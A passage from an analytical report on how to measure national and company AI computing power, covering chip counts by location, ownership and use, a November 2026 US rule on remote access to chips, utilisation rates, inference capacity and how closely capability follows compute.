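Malaysia's claim to these chips is a weak measure of its AI capability, because its own companies and government get no computing from them while the Chinese developer has them under contract. However, Malaysia could cut the power or send in the police, which Beijing could not do.

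Singapore's position depends on who controls the owner. If the company were a subsidiary of a Chinese firm, the second row would change to China. US export law already takes this approach. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate.

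The Chinese developer is doing the AI work on the chips, so the third row is the right one for estimating present capability. But the developer's access is less secure than it would be if the chips were in China. The US government can stop Nvidia from selling spare parts and new chips to the Singaporean company, or put the company on a trade blacklist. It can't easily switch off the 10,000 chips already in place, but a rental business that depends on buying Nvidia's next model has good reason to comply with US demands.

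The first three methods each assign every chip to one country, so national totals add up to the world total. The fourth counts the chips each government could cut off. Several governments can have that power over the same chip, so adding up the national totals would count many chips two or three times. This measure is better stated as a deduction from another total, for example by reporting how many chips China's companies use and how many of those foreign governments could cut off.

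Across the AI supply chain as a whole, counting by where companies are based gives very different results from counting by where the work is done. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided the chain into 137 elements and recorded which ones each country is linked to in each way. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one element, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link "alone establishes government control". Their count treats a small supplier and a dominant one alike, so it can't show how much computing power a country has.

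Public data on chips support the first two methods better than the others. Epoch AI's import figures count chips by location, and its ownership figures count them by owner. Its figures on users so far include only American developers, so no comparable dataset exists for counting chips by user, the method that matters most for estimating Chinese capability.

### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

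ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e of computing power abroad, which appears to be the only public figure for the total. Adding this to the middle estimate of 1.9 million H100e for Chinese-owned chips gives 2.9 million, about 50% more. China's share of the world's AI computing power would then be 14% or 15% by use, compared with 9% or 10% by ownership.

Two rough checks suggest that 1 million is possible but would be hard to overlook. At the long-term prices SemiAnalysis recorded in August 2025, which come to $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e per hour, renting that much would cost $11 billion to $14 billion a year. That is nearly as much as OpenAI's entire cloud bill for 2025. The chips would also need 0.8 to 1.5 gigawatts of power, depending on their generation. Thailand's total data-centre capacity is only a few hundred megawatts, so most of the chips would have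 to be outside the country. Until someone finds sites or contracts that add up to roughly this amount, the figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The US government started looking for some of that evidence in August 2026. According to *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely and, separately, the countries with black markets in the chips. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. A White House official had accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips and of accessing them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

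A list of countries is a start, but it gives no quantities. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) pointed out that BIS still did not say how much computing power was involved when it announced new restrictions in November.

### The November 2026 rule

Until then, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a restricted chip could usually rent one. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Stanciuc noted in August that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud services, since its powers centered on the movement of physical goods.

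The new rule gets around this by regulating the chips that make the service possible. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

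Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, added up across the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s.

That is a small cluster by current standards. It would need little more than a megawatt of power, and Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, about 21 times as many, in 2024. The Singaporean company's 10,000 chips are 13 times the threshold.

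The rule adds together "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and balance work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between neighbouring buildings. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export.

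Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The penalty for carrying on without one is that they may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand, but much less so to one that already has all the chips it wants.

A second part of the rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this part if whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips meets certain reporting requirements. The exemption doesn't cover rentals, so an American company that wanted to rent out 10,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer would still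 need a licence for the chips.

Under the rule and the guidance from May, what US law requires now depends on where a chip is, who owns it and who uses it. In the example, either the location or the user would be enough to require a licence for a new shipment, but the Singaporean owner would not.

### What the rule would put on record

Licence applications could give BIS its first systematic information about Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. To judge an application, officials would presumably need to know which data centre was involved, how much computing power it planned to provide and to whom. The exporters' reports on American companies could add a partial record of US-owned chips in the five countries. These reports will be more useful for counting chips if they give models, quantities and sites.

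The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Even when nobody applies for a licence, these checks should leave records that BIS can request in an investigation.

But the record would have large gaps. It would cover only companies from China and the other listed countries. It would not show that Anthropic is using Amazon's or SpaceX's chips, so it could not help anyone compare American developers. And because the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, a Chinese company renting chips inside the United States would apparently not appear in the record.

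Data centres do not need a licence to rent chips to Chinese users for recommender systems. BIS does not consider these systems a comparable threat, which may be right, but the exemption means that a large social media company could rent thousands of chips without appearing in the record. If the company later used the chips to train a language model, the data centre would need a licence but might not notice the change. Meta's case shows that outsiders struggle to tell these two uses apart even when a company publishes detailed accounts.

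Small rentals are also missing. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and have 7,000 without any single rental crossing the threshold. It could not easily train one large model on chips scattered across ten providers, but it could run a popular chatbot on them. The rule is therefore better suited to catching training than inference, and the records it creates would miss more of the inference.

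A company can hide its rentals by using a front company in a third country. The provider needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of who the customer is, and a plausible Thai or Singaporean intermediary makes that harder to prove. If the rule works as intended, open rentals will fall and hidden ones will make up a larger share of those that remain. A fall in the recorded total after February could therefore mean that Chinese developers have lost access to chips, or that they are still renting them without BIS knowing.

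Counting chips by who uses them instead of who owns them can change an estimate of China's capability by up to 1 million H100e. On the figures above, that is about a third of the computing power that Chinese companies use.

### What cloud providers know about their customers

To bill its customers, a cloud provider has to know who is paying, which chips it has set aside for them and for how long. It can also measure how much electricity the chips draw. This is much better information than outside analysts have, and for large customers most of it is in a few contracts. CoreWeave's two biggest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 65% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%.

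The provider may not know who uses the chips. If Microsoft rents capacity from CoreWeave and passes some of it to another developer, CoreWeave's records list only Microsoft as the customer. Bills also don't show who ultimately owns the customer. Customer identity checks are becoming more common for this reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy on chip exports to China called for such checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, and Nvidia has begun demanding customer lists from neoclouds before supplying them with chips.

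A registry that was meant to show use would need a quarterly report on each large contract:

| Information | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Site, chip models and number of chips reserved | Provider |
| Customer's legal name and ultimate parent | Provider, after checking |
| Start and end dates, and whether the customer has sole use | Provider |
| How much the customer has passed on, and to whom | Customer |
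| General purpose, such as training, inference or recommendations | Customer |

The fourth row prevents double counting. Suppose a provider rents 60,000 H100e to one company, which passes 20,000 of them to another. Adding up what each company rents gives 80,000, although only 60,000 exist. The registry should credit the first company with the 40,000 it kept and the second with 20,000.

The reports can also check each other. For every company,

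chips owned + chips rented in = own use + chips rented out + idle chips.

If a provider owns 100,000 H100e and reports 60,000 rented out, 25,000 in its own use and 5,000 idle, the registry's keeper knows that 10,000 are unaccounted for and can ask the provider about them. The keeper can also follow up when a customer reports renting more or less than its provider says it supplied. A provider and customer could still agree on a false figure, but they would have to keep it consistent with the provider's power use and accounts.

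Contracts don't show how much computing power DeepMind or Meta's laboratory uses, because their parent companies allocate most of their chips internally. A registry would have to require each parent company to report how it divides its chips, and no second party could confirm the answer. The report would at least need a standard unit. Google has said that half of its capacity serves its cloud business, but not whether it measured capacity in electricity, money or FLOP/s. Those shares could be quite different in a fleet that mixes several generations of chips.

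## How much computing the chips can deliver

Knowing how many chips a developer can use gives only an upper limit on the computing it gets from them. For one training run, the total is

FLOP = chips × rated speed × utilisation × share assigned to the run × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that goes into calculations the model needs. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, puts all of them on one run for 90 days and achieves 35%. At the H100's dense 16-bit rating, this gives

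100,000 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.35 × 1 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

If the developer assigns only a tenth of its chips to the run, the total falls to 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the developer's registry entry stays the same.

The rated speed and the utilisation figure have to be based on the same numerical precision. Most published utilisation figures are relative to a chip's 16-bit speed, but H100e is based on 8-bit speed. An analyst who multiplied the 8-bit rating by a 16-bit utilisation figure of 35% would get twice the right answer.

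### How much of the rated speed developers achieve

Developers calculate utilisation from the rate at which a model processes tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. According to *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, and running the finished model takes about two. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, and in many current models they are a small part of the total.

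The AI company Reflection has published unusually full figures for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the main training run took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Utilisation was 21% during steady running and 18% on average, because the system took time to regain full speed after each restart. Only 77% of the 21.9 days produced progress that Reflection kept. The chips therefore delivered useful computing at about 14% of their rated speed (18% × 77%).

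These figures can be checked in two ways. The formula gives 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Beam's size and its 23.8 trillion training tokens give

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,

which is close. An analyst who knew only the number of chips and days, and assumed 35%, would have estimated 9.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, almost three times too much.

Much of the lost time came from failures. The run restarted 103 times, and it typically took about an hour to get the chips back near full speed. Reflection then fixed several problems before the last fifth of the run, and the productive share of time rose from 73% to 92%. A developer can therefore get a quarter more computing from the same chips within weeks without any change in ownership records.

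Other published figures are also well below 35%:

| Training | Chips | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Small Turkish legal models | H100s at a Spanish supercomputing centre | 19–21% |
| Beam, running steadily | 6,144 GB300s | 21% |
| Beam, including lost time | 6,144 GB300s | 14% |
| xAI's fleet | About 500,000 Nvidia chips | 11% |

The Turkish figures are from *Mecellem Models* (2026). The 11% figure for xAI comes from an internal memo described in The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival company called 11% very low but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to pass 40%. At 11%, 500,000 chips do the same work as about 157,000 of the same chips at 35%.

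Larger runs tend to have lower utilisation because more chips have to wait for one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that splitting a model into four successive stages can leave chips idle 15% to 25% of the time. Researchers also stop to study results between runs, so demand for chips comes in bursts.

Analysts have to assume a figure for most developers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use 15% to 35% for the main stage of training. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The difference matters because reinforcement learning now takes so many chips. Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, more than twice the chip-days of the main run. About four fifths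 of those chips were generating practice answers at any time, a kind of job for which the training formula works poorly.

### Why equal H100e can do unequal work

H100e and TPP both credit a chip with the highest arithmetic speed on its datasheet. Whether a developer can use that speed depends partly on the type of number the chip is working with. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026), Huawei's Ascend 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which some developers now use in training. Its 8-bit rating is for whole numbers, which are better suited to running a finished model. A 910C has about 0.8 times the speed of an H100 when both train at 16 bits, but about 0.4 times when the H100 trains at 8 bits and the 910C stays at 16. The usual conversion of 0.76 H100e per 910C fits only when both train at 16 bits.

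Slower chips can have an advantage in memory. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each. Holding them takes at least 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 22 Ascend 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. Those 22 Ascends amount to only 17 H100e, so their owner could load the model with about half as much rated computing power.

Memory speed matters too. A chip often has to wait for data, which is common in inference. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that a chip can look busy during these waits while doing less useful arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, but its larger and faster memory usually lets it serve more users.

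Training speed also depends on the links between chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning machines at random to a job on a 512-chip cluster can make the job two to three times slower. Mixing generations of chips also slows training, since fast chips wait for slow ones. Tom's Hardware reported this as a reason SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for inference instead of training its own models there.

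Some chips are spares. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the main job and kept the other eight for minor work and emergencies. At that rate, its 6,144 training chips would have taken up 96 racks, and an ownership record would list all 6,912 chips in them.

Older chips also need more electricity for the same work. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a 910C uses about three times as much energy per token as Huawei's newer 950DT. A site with a fixed power supply could therefore produce about three times as many tokens if it replaced its 910Cs with 950DTs.

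### What Huawei's Ascend chips achieve in training

The best recent measurements come from *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Zhejiang University and Huawei. The team trained a small model of about 7 billion parameters on 64 Ascend 910Cs. Utilisation was 36% with widely used training software and 48% with the team's own. Poor software has been one of the main complaints about Chinese chips, and Epoch AI describes the tools around them as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". A one-third gain from software alone suggests that some of the shortfall is temporary.

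The same team also trained a model with 505 billion parameters, about the size of Beam, on 384 chips. Utilisation fell to 19%. The chips spent 65% of the time calculating and 31% waiting for data from one another, so even while calculating they averaged about 29% of their rated speed.

Each Ascend 910C delivered about 135 trillion FLOP/s, compared with about 470 trillion for an Nvidia GB300 in Beam's steady training. The GB300 was thus 3.5 times as fast in practice, while its 16-bit rating is about three times as high, so the 910C lost only slightly more of its rated speed than the GB300 did.

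That comparison favors Huawei. Beam ran on 16 times as many chips, which is harder, and the Ascend measurement covered only 21 training steps lasting less than three minutes altogether, so it doesn't measure failures over several weeks. Most of the team behind the Ascend measurement also work for Huawei.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate a much larger gap. In their model, a GB300 delivers eight to ten times as much training as a 910C or a 950DT, after allowing for failures and delays. They estimate that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days for the main training of a model like Kimi K3, and that 50,000 GB300s could in theory do it in about five.

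The five-day estimate assumes much better performance than Reflection achieved. At Reflection's 14% of the 16-bit rating, 50,000 GB300s would take about 18 days, which would cut Nvidia's advantage to a factor of less than three. An experienced developer training at 8 bits might get much closer to five days. The gap therefore depends on both the chips and who runs the Nvidia cluster.

If the ratio of eight to ten is right, H100e overstates the Ascend's value for training about threefold. Huawei's chips from 2024 and 2025 make up roughly 710,000 of China's 1.9 million H100e. Counting them at a third of their rated value would reduce China's total for training to about 1.4 million. The Ascend test by Sun and colleagues suggests a smaller reduction, so 1.4 million is better treated as a low estimate.

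The rated speeds are themselves uncertain. You et al. found figures from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s for versions of the older 910B. They use 780 to 800 trillion for the 910C, but the results from Sun et al. imply a rating of about 706 trillion. At that rating, a 910C would be worth 0.71 H100e instead of 0.76.

Developers can still train large models on Chinese chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the training took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 33 days. They think Meituan used 910Bs or similar chips, because it said the chips had less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H800. This is good evidence that such training is possible, but Meituan did not publish the duration, utilisation or failure rate, so the run is weak evidence of how efficient the training is.

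### Chips that are not running

About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), says that the United States had allowed the sales but Beijing had not approved large imports. Beijing did not want Chinese companies to become more dependent on American technology. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

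The stockpile equals 600,000 H100e, nearly a third of the middle estimate for the total in China at the end of 2025. How a record treats it depends on what the record counts, such as approved sales or chips that have reached the mainland. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites House committee documents showing that the Commerce Department approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. An analyst working from those licences would add 879,000 chips to China's total, while Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 H200s had reached the mainland by November.

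The chips in Hong Kong matter to a forecast because Beijing could let them in at any time. According to an earlier report cited by Reuters, officials had told companies that they might receive fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and that they should use these for training and Chinese chips for inference. Even with full approval, companies would not put all 600,000 to work immediately. At CoreWeave's 2024 rate of power per chip, the chips would need about 880 megawatts, five times what the working buildings at Horinger use.

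Prices suggest that the delay is hurting Chinese developers. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Companies probably wouldn't pay that much if they could easily find good chips sitting idle.

Chinese data centres have some unused space, but it is hard to tell how much of it contains chips. About 24% of the racks around Horinger are empty, so they hold no idle chips. The industry ministry's plan to link public computing centres suggests that officials think some installed chips are also underused. Neither fact is enough to estimate how many chips are underused nationally.

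American chips can also lack power or cooling. In January, 3DTested (2026) reported Epoch AI's finding that SpaceX's Colossus 2 had only 350 megawatts of cooling, too little for the 550,000 Blackwell chips its owner had advertised. At about 2,090 watts per chip, 350 megawatts would support roughly 167,000 of them. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May, but a delay of months is enough to change which developer can train the largest model in a given year.

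### Experiments, final runs and users

Developers divide their working chips between research, training and inference. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on computing for inference, a split of 74% to 26%.

By 2025 inference had a larger share, but the sources disagree about how large:

| Basis for the 2025 estimate | Inference share |
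|---|---|
| Payments to Microsoft in audited accounts | 36% |
| Reported fourfold rise in inference costs | 44% |
| Epoch AI's reading of reported figures | About half |

OpenAI's accounts, summarised in *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), show that it paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for the cost of revenue, which should include most inference. But OpenAI also rented from other companies, and it may have recorded some of the cost of serving free users elsewhere. CGTN (2026) carried the report that inference costs had quadrupled. If they rose from $1.8 billion, they would be $7.2 billion, or 44% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill. Epoch AI says only that the split was roughly even.

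Developers use most of their research computing for work other than the final training of released models, such as running smaller experiments, generating training data and training models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 (about 7% of its whole computing budget). For two Chinese developers whose share offerings disclosed their costs, the figures were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models and falls to 12.2% without them.

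These are shares of money. Final runs probably use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so their share of the FLOP would be higher.

A developer can also concentrate a larger share of its chips on one run than an annual average suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in the middle of 2024. OpenAI's total grew from about 100,000 H100e to nearly 400,000 that year, which suggests it had around 200,000 at the time. GPT-4.5 would then have occupied 20% to 50% of the company's chips for several months. A share in that range is more realistic than 7% for estimating the largest model a developer could train.

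The ranges for GPT-4.5 also show that even a good chip count leaves much uncertainty about training compute. At 35% utilisation, the smaller cluster and shorter time give 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the larger cluster and longer time give 4.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The largest training run also does not necessarily grow at the same rate as the stock of chips. In its analysis of GPT-5, Epoch AI noted that training runs had been growing more slowly while companies kept building data centres, which left more spare computing power relative to the size of each run.

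### How many copies of a model a stock can run

Inference is easier to estimate from a chip count than training is, because separate groups of chips can share the work. A "copy" means one stream of work, such as an AI agent writing software, and many copies can use the same loaded model.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite a test in which a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, apparently running DeepSeek's V4 Pro. That figure includes text the model read as well as text it wrote. Suppose each copy works without a break, writes 50 tokens a second and reads nine tokens for each one it writes. It then processes 500 tokens a second, or 43 million a day. An owner with 100,000 H100e of these chips could run:

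| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e, at 2.27 H100e per GB300 | 44,000 chips |
| 72 chips per rack | 610 racks |
| 79 billion tokens per rack per day | 48 trillion tokens a day |
| Half of the chips assigned to inference | 24 trillion |
| 60% of the test speed in everyday use | 14.5 trillion |
| 43 million tokens per copy per day | about 340,000 copies |

The 60% is close to the middle of the discount range that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham apply to their estimates for Huawei's systems. The most uncertain assumption is how much each copy reads. An agent working through a large body of code might read 99 tokens for each one it writes, which would cut the result to about 34,000 copies. Servers can reuse some earlier calculations, so the true reduction would probably be smaller.

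Ascend chips do relatively well at inference. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 of them could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro under realistic conditions. With the same assumptions about each copy, that would be enough for 72,000 to 111,000 copies. If the chips are 910Cs, this comes to six to nine copies per H100e, compared with about seven for the GB300s before setting aside half for other uses. The Huawei figure comes from a model and the Nvidia figure from a test with favourable settings, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, H100e appears to be a much fairer measure of the Ascend for inference than for training.

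Those 16,000 chips would make up less than 1% of China's estimated computing power. DeepSeek's paying customers use roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so the chips could serve much of that demand and possibly all of it. Serving all of it would be more likely with V4 Flash, a smaller DeepSeek model, because the same chips could process about three and a half times as many tokens.

Uncertainty about smuggling changes China's total by less than a factor of two, and the choice of model can change the number of copies the chips can run by more than that. Any estimate of copies therefore needs to name the model. Even many copies of a weaker model may not be able to do the same job as a stronger one.

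When two owners run the same model, however, most of these assumptions cancel out. An owner with three times as many similar chips can run about three times as many copies. Open-weight models such as Beam make that comparison realistic, because owners without a research laboratory can run them. In a review of its work from 2025, Epoch AI expected the capabilities of the leading models to become widely available in less than a year.

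Ownership records are therefore better evidence of how much AI work an actor could run than of who has the best model. Making the best model takes good methods and enough chips committed to one training run for months, and a list of owners shows neither. Even a good estimate of how many copies of a model an actor could run doesn't show whether the actor can get the model, because the best models are often closed. A state might have enough chips to run a million copies of a leading American model but no access to it.

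## How closely AI capability follows computing power

Adding compute reliably improves a model if the developer keeps the same methods and data. Compute is a much weaker guide to how two developers compare, because their methods and data differ. Across 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, training compute explained only about a third of the differences in scores on a standard test.

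### Scaling laws

Under scaling laws, a language model's average error in predicting the next token, called the loss, falls smoothly as the developer adds compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a common form of this relationship:

loss = 1070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7,

where C is training compute in FLOP. The formula assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The rest of the loss shrinks like this:

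| Training compute, FLOP | Removable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.204 | 1.904 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.143 | 1.843 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.100 | 1.800 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 0.070 | 1.770 |

Each row uses ten times the compute of the row above and has 30% less removable loss. Halving the removable loss takes about 90 times the compute. Because the loss falls this slowly, an analyst who misjudges a training run's compute by a factor of two gets the removable loss wrong by only about 10%.

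Loss is hard to relate to anything a model does in practice, so most comparisons use benchmark scores. These tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, suggest a reason. If a correct answer needs T correct tokens in a row, the chance of getting them all right is about

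e<sup>−(removable loss × T)</sup>.

When mistakes are rare, the error rate is close to the removable loss times T, so halving the error rate also takes about 90 times the compute. A model that gets 10% of questions wrong would need about 90 times as much training compute to get 5% wrong, and about 8,000 times as much to get 2.5% wrong. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that tokens are independent, and it holds methods and data fixed.

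### Comparing hundreds of models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much of the variation in 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro came from training compute, from progress shared by the whole field, and from each developer's own methods (the "secret sauce"). MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice test that covers many subjects.

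Compute explained 32% of the variation in the full sample and 45% among 122 models from major developers. The three factors together explained 53% in the full sample. The other 47% came from things specific to each model, such as specialisation or luck in training.

On average, ten times the compute raised a score of 50% to 69%. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, it raised a score of 50% to only 61%. The smaller gain is more relevant for comparing leading developers.

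The unexplained part is large when converted into compute. Among the ten main developers, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th, even after Mertens and colleagues adjusted for developer and release date. An analyst who knew a model's exact training compute, developer and release date would still face an 80% range of roughly a factor of six in either direction. Most chip estimates in use today have smaller errors. The range should be narrower for a developer's best model, since the sample includes many small and specialised ones.

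### The 80–90% figure for leading models

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This is the most encouraging figure for anyone estimating capability from chips, but it comes from breaking down the scores of only two models, so it does not describe variation among many leading models. The two were the best model in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) and the best in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5).

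It also uses an outside guess that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train. Epoch AI's estimates of the model's chips and training time imply 1.1 to 4.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the guess is 8 to 36 times as high. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

To check whether their result depended on the outside guesses, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. The best model in the last period was then DeepSeek's V3, which they put at about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives only 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for DeepSeek-R1, a later model built on V3. The higher figure apparently counts all of V3's parameters, not just the active ones.

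The table keeps the study's estimate of what compute is worth and changes only the compute of the final model. It shows how much of the improvement in scores since Llama 2, measured in log-odds, compute would explain:

| Final model | Training compute, FLOP | Share of improvement due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, as in the study | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 115% |
| GPT-4.5, from chips and time | 1.1–4.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 67–87% |
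| DeepSeek V3, as in the study | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3, active parameters | about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 30% |

A share above 100% means GPT-4.5 scored lower than its supposed compute would predict. These shares are approximate, because a full correction would also re-estimate the value of compute. Compute still looks like the main reason the largest models improved, but an efficient follower seems to have improved mostly in other ways.

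The same accounting problem affects estimates of a developer's "secret sauce", meaning how efficiently it uses compute compared with others. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute 61 times as efficiently as small developers, and that DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Counting inactive parameters makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was. Microsoft looks more efficient than it was because its small Phi models learned partly from text written by larger models, and its total leaves out the compute behind those larger models.

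The sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The leading models of 2026 may therefore follow a different pattern.

### A single scale for capability

Benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assume that

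score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, a computer can find the capabilities and difficulties that fit all the scores best.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). The index uses a model's best score on each benchmark, however much computing the model used to answer, so it mixes the effects of training with those of longer reasoning.

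Ho and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in training compute added about 0.39 units to a model's capability on their scale. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold advantage in compute equalled about eight months of progress. It also corresponded to completing tasks that take a person about four times as long.

The estimate of 0.39 comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The same advantage is worth six to ten months, depending on the family. A single number for overall capability also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images.

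### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If better methods let a developer reach the same result with a third of the compute, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP counts as 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of effective compute. Despite its name, algorithmic efficiency usually includes gains from better data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly the compute needed for a given performance falls. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that this compute halved every 8.4 months across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

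Later estimates range much more widely. Ho and colleagues derived a central estimate of 6 from the Llama models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and estimates 10, including improvements made after the main stage of training. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports only 1.57, based on experiments that combined the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025.

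Mertens and colleagues estimated shared progress at a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4 a year. In their regression, all of that gain came before mid-2024, so even a well-measured average may not describe any particular year.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gains in algorithmic efficiency. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, and found that most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half.

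| Source | Growth in efficiency per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
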